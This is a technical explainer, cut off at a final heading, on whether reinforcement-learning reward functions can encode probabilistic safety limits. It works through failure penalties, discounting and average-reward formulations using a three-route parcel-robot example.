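# The reward hypothesis and its limits: when a reward function can encode a probabilistic safety specification

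## What does the reward hypothesis claim, and what is a probabilistic safety specification?

The reward hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and learns to maximize the total. According to the hypothesis, a designer can express any goal as a reward. A probabilistic safety specification is a requirement such as "reach a failure state in at most 5% of runs". Engineers routinely write such requirements, which look like clear examples of goals. Whether a reward can express one is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on exactly what "reward", "safe" and "express" mean.

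### Sutton's hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. It claims that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can sensibly be regarded as maximizing the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", called the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) attributes the hypothesis to Sutton. The slides for that paper also name Michael Littman, another computer scientist, and Sutton has credited Littman with suggesting the idea.

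In the reward hypothesis, "scalar" means that the reward is a single number, so a robot that should be quick, cheap and safe gets one number covering all three goals. The sum is cumulative, so a low reward now can be worth accepting for higher rewards later. The goal is to maximize the expected value of this sum, which is its average over all possible runs, rather than the result of any particular run.

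Many goals can easily be expressed this way. For a maze, the reward can be −1 for every step before the exit, so the best policy is to take the quickest way out. In a standard teaching example, a robot that collects empty cans in an office receives 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Rewards ordinarily handle safety through penalties like this −3, which doesn't specify how many rescues the owner will accept.

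Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied the hypothesis to human moral judgement. They distinguished reward from pleasure, which often accompanies it. The hypothesis also differs from the later claim by David Silver and colleagues (2021) that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. That claim concerns what produces intelligence rather than what a reward can express.

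Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, write that the reward hypothesis began as a way of organising thought about goals, much like the expected utility hypothesis in economics, and that researchers now often presuppose it. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, distinguishes two readings. The first is advice on research strategy, that progress will be fastest if people concentrate on problems with a single objective. The second is a narrower but stronger claim, that a single reward function suffices for any problem that anyone wants an agent to solve. The second reading is the one that matters for safety specifications, and unlike the first, it can be proved or refuted by counterexample.

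Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions that a goal must meet for a suitable reward to exist. This leaves open whether a given goal, such as a limit on the probability of failure, meets them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the hypothesis as axiomatically settled by Bowling and colleagues, but "settled" here does not mean "proved true", since they neither simply affirm nor refute it.

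### States, policies and returns

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. A state describes the situation at one moment. For a robot that carries parcels across a building site, it might include the robot's position and battery charge. In each state the robot can choose among several actions, and the model gives the probability of every possible next state for each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The state description must therefore include anything that affects what happens next, such as whether the robot's wheels are wet.

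A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises. For example, "at the crane, always turn left" is a stationary and deterministic rule.

The return is the sum of the rewards along one run. Usually it is a discounted sum,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 5 that lies two steps ahead adds only $0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run goes on for ever; with $\gamma = 1$ every reward counts in full. The value of a policy is its expected return from the start, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. When the states and actions are finite in number and $\gamma$ is below 1, at least one optimal policy is both stationary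 and deterministic.

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give several reasons for focusing on Markov rewards. These rewards match the everyday idea of a situation's immediate worth, and they are standard in the field. The paper also argues that rewards that depend on the whole history may not be reasonable to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

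For safety, the designer marks some states as failure states: the robot at the bottom of an excavation, the robot in contact with a person. Write $F$ for the set of them. The failure probability of a policy is the probability that a run ever reaches one,

$$p(\pi) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi\left(S_t \in F \text{ for some } t \ge 0\right),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$. There is no discounting here. A fall at step 500 counts exactly as much as a fall at step 5. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return on the task itself, with safety left out of account.

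### Five ways of asking for safety

"Be safe" can mean several different things, and a reward that copes with one of them may be useless for the next.

| Specification | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Never fail | $p(\pi) = 0$ |
| Fail as rarely as possible | minimise $p(\pi)$ |
| Do the task well within a probability limit | maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $p(\pi) \le \delta$ |
| Meet the limit from every state | maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $p_s(\pi) \le \delta$ for every state $s$ outside $F$ |
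| Keep an expected cost under a budget | maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(S_t, A_t)\right] \le b$ |

Here $\delta$ is the chosen limit, $p_s(\pi)$ is the probability that a run starting in state $s$ fails, $A_t$ is the action at step $t$, $c$ is a cost attached to states and actions, $\gamma_c$ is its discount factor, and $b$ is the budget.

"Never fail" and "fail as rarely as possible" are different requirements when some failures are unavoidable. If a gust of wind topples even the most careful robot once in a thousand runs, no policy satisfies "never fail", but the most careful policy still satisfies "fail as rarely as possible". The second requirement can demand a lot for a small gain in safety. If a robot can cut its risk from 0.0010 to 0.0009 by taking all day over each parcel, it has to take all day. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of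 Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list several versions of "never fail", in which the agent must stay within a cost threshold with probability 1. In one version, the threshold changes over time.

A probabilistic safety specification sets a chosen limit, $\delta$, on the probability of failure. Among policies that meet the limit, the one that performs the task better ranks higher, even if its failure probability is 0.04 and the other's is 0.01. No amount of task performance makes up for exceeding the limit. This jump at $\delta$ is unusual for an objective based on reward, which is added up.

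Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint, where "joint" means that the limit covers the whole run at once. A limit of 1% on each separate step would allow a failure probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, over 100 independent steps. They add that the joint version is hard to solve directly, so most researchers either make strong assumptions or solve an easier problem instead. One easier problem limits the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit, so a policy that meets this limit also meets the original one. But this substitute can be far too cautious. If a robot enters an unsafe area in 1% of its runs and takes ten steps to leave each time, its probability of a visit is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1.

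Engineers routinely use limits of this kind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification rules for large aeroplanes (CS-25) require catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which the agency interprets in its guidance as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, grades safety functions by four "integrity levels". For functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the lowest level corresponds to an average probability of dangerous failure on demand between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the highest to a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

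One figure is per flight hour and the other is per demand, so neither is directly a failure probability per run. For example, at one in a billion per hour, a ten-hour flight carries a risk of about one in a hundred million. But in both cases, designers work to a target that people have set above zero.

A limit on failure probability may also apply either to the average over starting states or to each starting state. Suppose half of all runs begin on the paved side of the site, where the robot never fails, and half on the muddy side, where it fails in 10% of runs. The average failure probability is 5%, which meets a 5% limit, but runs from the muddy side have twice the permitted risk.

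Szepesvári gives a small example of how a constraint on an average affects the choice of policy. An agent in the left of two states may stay or move right, and an agent in the right state can only stay. The agent must maximise one signal while keeping the average of a second at or above zero. Moving right earns +1 on the first signal and −1 on the second, being in the right state earns +1 on both, and staying on the left earns 0 on both. Only the first step counts. If half the runs start on the left, the agent may always move, because the gains on the right cancel the losses. If three quarters start there, it must stay two times in three. If all of them do, it must never move. So the best behaviour in the left state depends on how often runs start there, which has nothing to do with the agent's current situation.

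A limit that must hold from every state removes this dependence, but in some environments no policy can satisfy it. Before a run fails, it often passes through states in which failure has become likely, such as a skid, and the 5% limit applies there too.

Judging by the survey by Wachi and colleagues, which lists several well-known algorithms built on it, the expected-cost budget is the most popular of the five in research. It is attractive because the cost, like the return, is an expected sum, so the two combine easily. An MDP with limits on further expected sums is called a constrained MDP. A budget on the average allows rare disasters. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other has an average cost of 1, so it meets a budget of 1. But the budget can also limit the probability of failure. If the cost is 1 on the first entry into a failure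 state and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, the expected cost equals the failure probability.

### What it means for a reward to encode a task

Abel and colleagues make the question precise with two characters. Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward for Bob, a learning agent who maximises whatever reward he receives. Her specification of the task is separate from the reward, so one can ask whether the reward captures it. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, a reward "realises" a task in an environment when the values it assigns to policies from the start state meet the task's conditions. There are three kinds of condition, and hence three senses in which a reward can encode a task.

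**One wanted policy is optimal.** Alice has a particular policy in mind, and no other policy has a higher value under her reward. This requirement is weak if it allows ties. A reward that is zero everywhere satisfies it for any policy, since all policies then have value zero and any policy Bob chooses is optimal. The requirement is useful only when unacceptable policies have a lower value than the one Alice wants.

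**The optimal policies are exactly the acceptable ones.** Alice sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable. Every acceptable policy must then have the highest value, and every unacceptable policy a strictly lower one. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser version in which acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. With a probability limit, Alice has to decide whether "acceptable" covers all the policies that meet the limit or only those that do the task best among them.

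**The reward ranks all policies as the task does.** Whenever Alice prefers one policy to another, the preferred policy must have the higher value. Abel and colleagues motivate this requirement with a textbook grid that contains a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not rank the others, even though walking into the fire is surely worse than standing still at the start. Bowling and colleagues interpret Sutton's hypothesis in this sense, so that for any preferences of the relevant kind, some reward and discounting must order the policies as those preferences do.

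*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses policy rankings to compare ways of writing down objectives. One such way is linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the robot never enters the pit". When neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, a formula in this logic can only split policies into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it cannot put three policies in a strict order.

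A probability limit, as an engineer would write it, does not fully rank policies. It does not determine whether a policy that fails in 6% of runs is better than one that fails in 90%, since both exceed the limit. A full ranking requires adding something to the specification.

### Three routes

We can reduce the parcel robot's problem to one decision, a choice among three routes at the start. Each route is a single step that ends either at the destination or in a failure state.

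| Route | Task reward | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 7 | 0.04 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 |

The task reward is an expected value, and it counts whether or not the run fails, so the figures include no penalty for an accident. The limit on the failure probability is $\delta = 0.05$. A policy may also choose a route at random before the run starts, in which case its task reward and failure probability are averages of the figures in the table, weighted by the probability of choosing each route.

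"Never fail" and "fail as rarely as possible" both lead to the slow route. The probability limit rules out the fast route, which has twice the permitted risk. Of the other two, the medium route scores higher on the task, 7 against 6, so a robot that has to commit to one route should take it. Because each route is a single step, with no halfway point where something could go wrong, applying the limit from every state gives the same answer. So does a budget of 0.05 with a cost of 1 per failure. The specification ranks the medium route first, the slow route second and the fast route last.

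However, the robot receives a reward rather than a specification. If it receives only the task reward, it takes the fast route, because that route's reward of 10 is the largest in the column. The obvious remedy is to add a penalty for failure, like the can-collecting robot's −3. The designer then has to find a penalty large enough that the robot doesn't take the fast route, but small enough that the medium route still scores higher than the slow one.

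## Does a large enough penalty for failure make an agent safe?

A large enough penalty makes an agent safe if "safe" means never failing, or failing as rarely as possible. Researchers have proved versions of both results. But a penalty may not work if "safe" means keeping the chance of failure within a limit such as 5%. On the parcel robot's three routes, no penalty of any size makes the robot choose the medium one.

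### When the agent can avoid failure altogether

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the most complete result for "never fail". It assumes deterministic dynamics, so each action has exactly one outcome. In some states, the agent has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever.

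The designer subtracts a penalty $c$ when the agent reaches a failure state. According to the theorem, there is a finite threshold $c^*$ such that, with any penalty above it, an optimal policy that starts in the viability kernel never fails. It also does the task as well as any other policy that never fails. The main assumptions are that the dynamics are deterministic, rewards are bounded, and an agent outside the kernel always fails within some fixed number of steps, $T$.

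The proof compares the value of leaving the kernel with the value of staying. A policy that stays never pays the penalty, so its value doesn't depend on $c$. Outside the kernel, the agent fails within $T$ steps whatever it does, so its value is at most

$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{T} c,$$

where $R \ge 0$ is an upper bound on the reward per step out there. The first term covers everything the agent might collect before it fails, and the second is the penalty at its most heavily discounted. Only the second term depends on $c$, so the designer can push the total as low as necessary. Once every step out of the kernel is worth less than every step that stays inside, no optimal policy leaves. Among the policies that stay, the task reward alone decides.

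*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains a simpler version of the argument, in which a failed agent pays a charge $C$ at every later step. Suppose task rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps. Comparing the best unsafe run with the worst safe one gives the condition

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

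With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough, so the penalty does not have to be enormous.

The penalty needed to prevent failure can be large if failure is slow to arrive. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near edge. Suppose the robot needs five time units to cross the shelf, and a reward $t$ units ahead is multiplied by $e^{-t}$. By their formula, the penalty must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes one time unit, and about 295 if it takes five. They therefore advise designers to penalize the earliest event that makes failure certain, which here is going over the edge rather than hitting the floor.

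The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In another example, a simulated satellite with a small thruster had to hold a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it earned 1 for resting at exactly the right point and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough, since a satellite that was bound to fail could earn no reward. When it earned 1 for being roughly at the right distance, at any speed, it could collect rewards on its way to a crash, and the penalty had to be 111. When the reward included deductions for speed and fuel use, the penalty had to be 136, because staying safe now reduced the reward. Massiani and colleagues found these penalties by computing the value of each of about 120,000 states, but designers who don't know their environment well enough to do that have to guess.

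Massiani and colleagues expect the theorem to hold when chance is involved, provided there are states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If there are no such states, they think "never fail" is the wrong requirement and a limit on risk would suit the system better. They also think penalties would make the agent worse at its task in that case.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) handles chance differently, with a safety filter that replaces any action that has even a small probability of taking the agent out of the safe set. The agent learns its task with the filter in place, and the researchers prove that it can then do as well as the best policy that never fails. They observed no failures during training on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The filter removes the need to choose a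 penalty, but the proof assumes that the filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe one.

### When some failures are unavoidable

If even the best policy sometimes fails, a penalty can at most make failure as rare as possible. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL* (short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), worked out how large the penalty must be. They consider undiscounted tasks in which every run ends at a goal or in an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of failure from every state.

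In one example, a small penalty backfires. An agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away. If the step into the unsafe state also has a penalty of 1, the agent goes straight there, because that ends the run sooner. It goes to the goal only if the penalty for that step is more than 2.

For the general case, suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and so finitely many deterministic policies. Then there is a smallest non-zero gap between the failure probabilities of two policies, and a largest gap between their task returns. If the penalty multiplied by the smallest gap in risk exceeds the largest gap in return, no task reward can make up for extra risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues turn this into a formula for the reward on failure,

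$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}.$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards. $D$, the "diameter", is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and policies. $\kappa$, the "controllability", is the smallest difference between any two policies in the probability of ending safely, where each pair is compared at the state where they differ most. Read literally, this definition gives $\kappa = 0$ whenever two policies are equally safe, so it makes sense only for policies that differ in safety. If the reward for failure is below both this formula's value and $R_{\min}$, the optimal policy is safe.

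The 2023 paper also claims the converse, that the optimal policy is unsafe with any reward for failure above this value. The parcel robot's routes are a counterexample. Each run lasts one step, so $D = 1$. The smallest gap in failure probability is between the medium and slow routes, so $\kappa = 0.04$. With task rewards from 6 to 10, the formula gives $-4/0.04 = -100$. But if a failed run earns −50 instead of its task reward, the fast route is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, the medium route 4.72 and the slow route 6, so the robot already takes the safest route. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) replaced the exact formula with an upper and a lower bound in a poster version of *ROSARL*. They also proved that computing the smallest safe penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the environment grows.

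For practical use, they offer a shortcut in which the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state. When it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest value minus the highest, or the worst reward it has seen so far if that is lower. This amounts to setting $\kappa = 1$, which suits a deterministic environment. In a random one, accidents lower the value estimates, which increases the penalty. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) still use the difference between the highest and lowest values. They stress that the method works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

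In the 2023 experiments, an agent on a small grid received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, lost 0.1 per step and had to avoid lava close to its starting point. A random move replaced its chosen one with probability 0, 0.25 or 0.5. When random moves were more likely, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer paths. Its failure rate still rose, because random moves near the start sometimes took it into the lava.

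A harder test used a robot from OpenAI's Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, that had to drive past several hazards to a goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ended each run at the first collision. They added their penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO and two methods that explicitly limit expected cost, with the limit set to zero. Over ten training runs per method, the other three methods learned short, risky paths and kept colliding fairly often. The agent with the learned penalty collided much less often but earned lower returns. In a version where collisions didn't end the run, which the theorem doesn't cover, it still had fewer collisions than the others but struggled to do the task.

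On their 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues ask whether a scalar reward is enough to solve tasks safely, and answer "Yes!" This is correct under their definition of safety, which is failing as rarely as possible.

Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, go further and claim that the size of the penalty doesn't matter. Their "safeguard" is a finite-state machine, a simple program that tracks a safety rule during the run. One rule in their Minecraft-like grid, for example, puts lava off limits until the agent has taken wood to a workbench. The agent receives a reward $r_N$ if it breaks the rule and $r_M$ otherwise. Their theorem is that, if some policy can reach the desired state without breaking the rule, then for any $r_N$ below $r_M$ the optimal policy maximises the probability of keeping to the rule.

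However, the proof treats $r_M$ as a constant that every safe run earns at every step, so no policy can gain by taking a risk. The parcel robot's slow route never fails, which satisfies the theorem's assumption. If a failed run earns 5, which is less than any of the three task rewards, the fast route is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5 = 9.5$. The robot therefore chooses it over the slow route, which is worth 6. So the theorem doesn't apply when some routes earn more than others, which is when safety and the task conflict.

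### Penalties on the three routes

Now suppose the parcel robot keeps its task reward in every run but loses $c$ whenever it fails. The expected reward is then $10 - 0.1c$ for the fast route, $7 - 0.04c$ for the medium route and 6 for the slow route.

| Penalty $c$ | Fast | Medium | Slow | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 6 | Fast |
| 25 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 | Fast |
| 40 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 | Fast and slow tie |
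| 50 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Slow |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Slow |

As the penalty rises past 40, the failure probability drops directly from 10% to zero. The medium route, which the specification ranks first, never has the highest expected reward. It does at least as well as the slow route only if the penalty is at most 25, and at least as well as the fast route only if the penalty is at least 50.

The medium route gains little reward for its added risk. Moving from the slow route to the medium one adds 1 to the reward and four percentage points to the risk, or 0.25 of reward per point. Moving from the medium route to the fast one adds 3 to the reward and six points to the risk, or 0.5 per point. A penalty for failure subtracts the same amount for every point of risk. If that amount is small enough for the medium route to score higher than the slow one, the fast route scores higher still.

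If the reward for the medium route were 8 instead of 7, penalties between about 33 and 50 would make the robot choose it. So a penalty can sometimes produce an intermediate risk. But to set that penalty, the designer would have to know the reward and risk of every route, and the 5% limit doesn't appear in the calculation. If the site manager tightened the limit to 3%, the robot would still take the medium route under the same penalty, despite its 4% risk.

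At a penalty of exactly 40, the fast and slow routes tie, so every random mixture of the two is also optimal. Tossing a coin between them gives a failure probability of 5%, which meets the limit, but always taking the fast route is equally good under this reward and fails twice as often. Massiani and colleagues describe the same problem in an example with a discounted risk limit of 0.01. The best permitted policy takes the risky action one time in ten, and only a penalty of 10 makes that policy optimal, but the same penalty also makes it optimal to take the risky action every time. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. Other rewards can have the same problem.

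### The failure rate that a penalty implies

A penalty for failure implies an acceptable failure rate for a given gain. The can-collecting robot received 1 for each can and −3 for a flat battery. Suppose a trip either brings back one can or ends with a flat battery, while staying put earns nothing. The trip is worthwhile if the risk of a flat battery is below 25%, because at 25% the expected reward is $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$. The rewards imply this threshold even if the owner never thought about it.

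Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this calculation for published research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They surveyed 19 papers and studied ten in detail, nine of which allowed the calculation. They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The car that crashed earned more reward under seven of the nine reward functions.

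They then worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If $q$ is the probability of a successful trip, the break-even point satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where each $G$ is the total reward for that outcome. As an illustration, take a 10-kilometre trip that earns 100 if it succeeds and −900 if the car crashes, with 0 for staying parked. Then $q = 0.9$. For every crash there are nine full trips and one half trip, so the reward accepts one collision every 95 kilometres.

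Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would still be worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

These comparisons are rough. The estimate for drunk teenagers comes from multiplying the crash rate for their age group by 37, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where crashes matter little. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used. The implied crash rate is only an upper limit, so a car trained on one of these rewards might crash less often. Still, a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

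Probably nobody chose these crash rates on purpose. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. A realistic standard would require much larger penalties. In the 10-kilometre example, a standard of one collision per million kilometres would require a crash penalty of about 10 million, or 100,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

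### What very large penalties cost

If the agent can avoid failure altogether, a penalty of that size does no harm in theory, but it can slow learning in practice. On the lava grid, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5, and even within that range the agent took longer to settle on a policy when the penalty was large.

A learning algorithm also crashes a lot early in training. If the penalty is heavy, it may correctly estimate that driving with its current policy is too dangerous, and get stuck never moving the car. Knox and colleagues don't accept this as an argument for lenient rewards, because the penalty needed to discourage crashes without discouraging driving depends on how good the driver currently is, and the definition of the task shouldn't. They suggest starting with a better policy, or using a small penalty at first and raising it to its proper level as the driving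 improves.

Massiani and colleagues mention poor exploration and numerical trouble as further drawbacks of a large penalty, and recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. They also note that their proof does not hold when a neural network estimates the values. In the proof, a penalty lowers the value of doomed states and leaves safe states alone. A network's estimates for the two are linked, and it is an open question whether some finite penalty is still enough.

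Some of the evidence on learning favors penalties. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods satisfied the constraints on Safety Gym tasks and outperformed algorithms designed for constraints. Omi and colleagues found that a larger penalty in the shooter game ViZDoom reduced the number of violations during training without lowering the final reward. The alternatives also have problems. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) write in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* that hard constraints often make policies perform worse, and that methods which blend constraints into the objective take a lot of tuning.

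A large penalty can also make the agent too cautious, and better learning doesn't fix this. Suppose the slow route fails in 3.99% of runs instead of never. The medium route, which fails in 4%, is then almost as safe and still earns 1 more, and both routes meet the 5% limit. But with any penalty above 10,000, the robot takes the slow route. Over 10,000 deliveries, it gives up 10,000 units of task reward to prevent an average of one failure.

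Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method leads to very risk-averse policies, because it treats every unsafe state as the worst possible outcome. They suggest smaller penalties for lesser harms, such as breaking a vase rather than hitting a baby. That would make the agent less cautious around vases, but how many it broke would depend on how much reward it could get by passing close to them.

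## What does discounting do to a probability of failure?

Each of the parcel robot's routes takes a single step, so the timing of a failure has not mattered so far. It matters a great deal in a run of thousands of steps, because most reinforcement learning algorithms discount rewards, and a discounted penalty depends on both how often the agent fails and how soon.

### Late failures almost vanish

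Let $\tau$ be the step at which a run first reaches a failure state, with $\tau = \infty$ if it never does. Suppose the only reward is −1 on first reaching failure. Without discounting, the return is −1 for a run that fails and 0 for any other run, so the expected return is exactly $-p(\pi)$, minus the failure probability. With discounting, a run that fails at step $\tau$ has a return of $-\gamma^{\tau}$, and the expected return is

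$$-\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma^{\tau}\right],$$

where $\gamma^{\infty}$ counts as 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 1 counts as 0.99 of a failure. A failure at step 500 counts as 0.0066, about 150 times less.

This can reverse the order of two policies. Policy A fails with probability 0.001 at every step for ever, so sooner or later it fails for certain. Policy B fails with probability 0.10 at the first step and never after that. Their discounted failure scores are

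$$\text{A: } \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^t (0.001)(0.999)^{t-1} = \frac{0.001\,\gamma}{1-0.999\,\gamma}, \qquad \text{B: } 0.10\,\gamma.$$

| Discount factor | Score of A | Score of B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.099 | A |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.10 | B |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | 0.10 | B |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy that always fails looks slightly safer than the one that survives nine times in ten. Their ranking reverses at a discount factor of about 0.991. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies both scores by the same number. An explicit limit doesn't help either if it applies to the discounted score. A policy that fails with probability 0.0005 per step scores 0.047 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so it passes a 5% limit even though it is certain to fail eventually.

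The discounted score is the right one in one situation, when the system has a geometric lifetime, meaning that it has the same chance, $1-\gamma$, of going out of service after each step. *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz's survey of objectives that combine different kinds of discounting, points out that discounting suits systems of this kind. For such a system, the score $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$ is the probability that it fails while still in service. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the average lifetime is 100 steps, and a robot that went out of service at that rate would be a little safer under policy A. But designers usually choose 0.99 because it makes learning work, and few intend it to mean that the robot will be scrapped after about 100 decisions.

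For any fixed policy, raising $\gamma$ towards 1 brings the score arbitrarily close to the true failure probability. How high $\gamma$ must be depends on the environment. If A's risk were 1 in 100,000 per step instead of 1 in 1,000, the scores would be in the right order only for $\gamma$ above about 0.99991. For any $\gamma$ below 1, a small enough risk per step will look harmless.

### Averaging instead of discounting

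Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, drop the discount factor altogether. The agent earns 1 for every step in a safe state and 0 for every step in an unsafe one, and the objective is the long-run average reward per step,

$$g(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{1}\{S_k \text{ is safe}\}\right].$$

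They also make the unsafe states absorbing, so a run that enters one stays there. A run that never fails then has an average reward of 1. A run that fails at step $\tau$ collects only $\tau$ rewards, so its average is $\tau/N$, which shrinks to 0 as $N$ grows. In the limit, every run therefore has an average of either 1 or 0, and the expected value is the probability of staying safe forever, $1 - p(\pi)$.

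A follow-up paper, *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026), proves this for every policy, including those that depend on the history. Because failure is permanent, the probability of being in an unsafe state at step $k$ equals the probability of having failed by step $k$. That probability rises towards $p(\pi)$ as $k$ grows, so its running average also converges to $p(\pi)$.

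The long-run averages are 0 for policy A and 0.9 for policy B, which is the right order, but averages over fewer steps can reverse it. Over the first 100 steps, A averages 0.95 and B averages 0.90. A's average falls to 0.63 by 1,000 steps and 0.10 by 10,000. The long-run averages also depend on the pit being an absorbing state, which the robot can't leave. If the robot could climb out, the average would measure the share of time it spent outside the pit, which can be close to 1 even for a robot that falls in every day.

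An average reward encodes "fail as rarely as possible" exactly, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for failure. A single stationary policy achieves the highest probability of staying safe from every starting state, and linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, finds it. The solution also identifies the states from which a 5% limit on the probability of failure is attainable, which are those where the best average reward is at least 0.95.

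Omidi and colleagues used this map to check an older method that computes safe states using a discount factor. They tested it on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep nearly upright despite random disturbances. Without discounting, the older method's result was closest to the set of states from which some policy is certain to keep the pendulum within bounds. At discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.98, it added a few states just outside that set, and at about 0.97 it added more. From each added state, every policy has some chance of letting the pendulum leave the bounds.

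Rewards from a finite number of steps don't affect a long-run average. If the robot's task reward were averaged in the same way, delivering a hundred parcels and then stopping would be worth as much as delivering none. Maximising the average also gives the safest policy, whereas the specification asks for the best policy with a risk of at most 5%. A designer can instead limit the average with a separate constraint, but a stationary policy may then no longer be good enough.

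Omidi and colleagues show this with three states: a start, a goal and a failure state. At the start, the agent can wait or make an attempt. Most attempts change nothing, but those that change the state lead to failure with probability 0.2, say, and to the goal with probability 0.8. A stationary policy that makes attempts with any positive probability eventually reaches one of these two states, so it fails in 20% of runs. If the probability of failure may not exceed 5%, the only permitted stationary policy is to wait forever. A better policy randomizes once, at the start. With probability 1/4 it keeps trying until it reaches the goal or fails, and otherwise it waits forever. It fails in 5% of runs and reaches the goal in 20%. By changing the numbers, Omidi and colleagues make the difference between the two kinds of policy in the probability of reaching the goal as close to 1 as they like.

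### A fixed horizon and a cost per step

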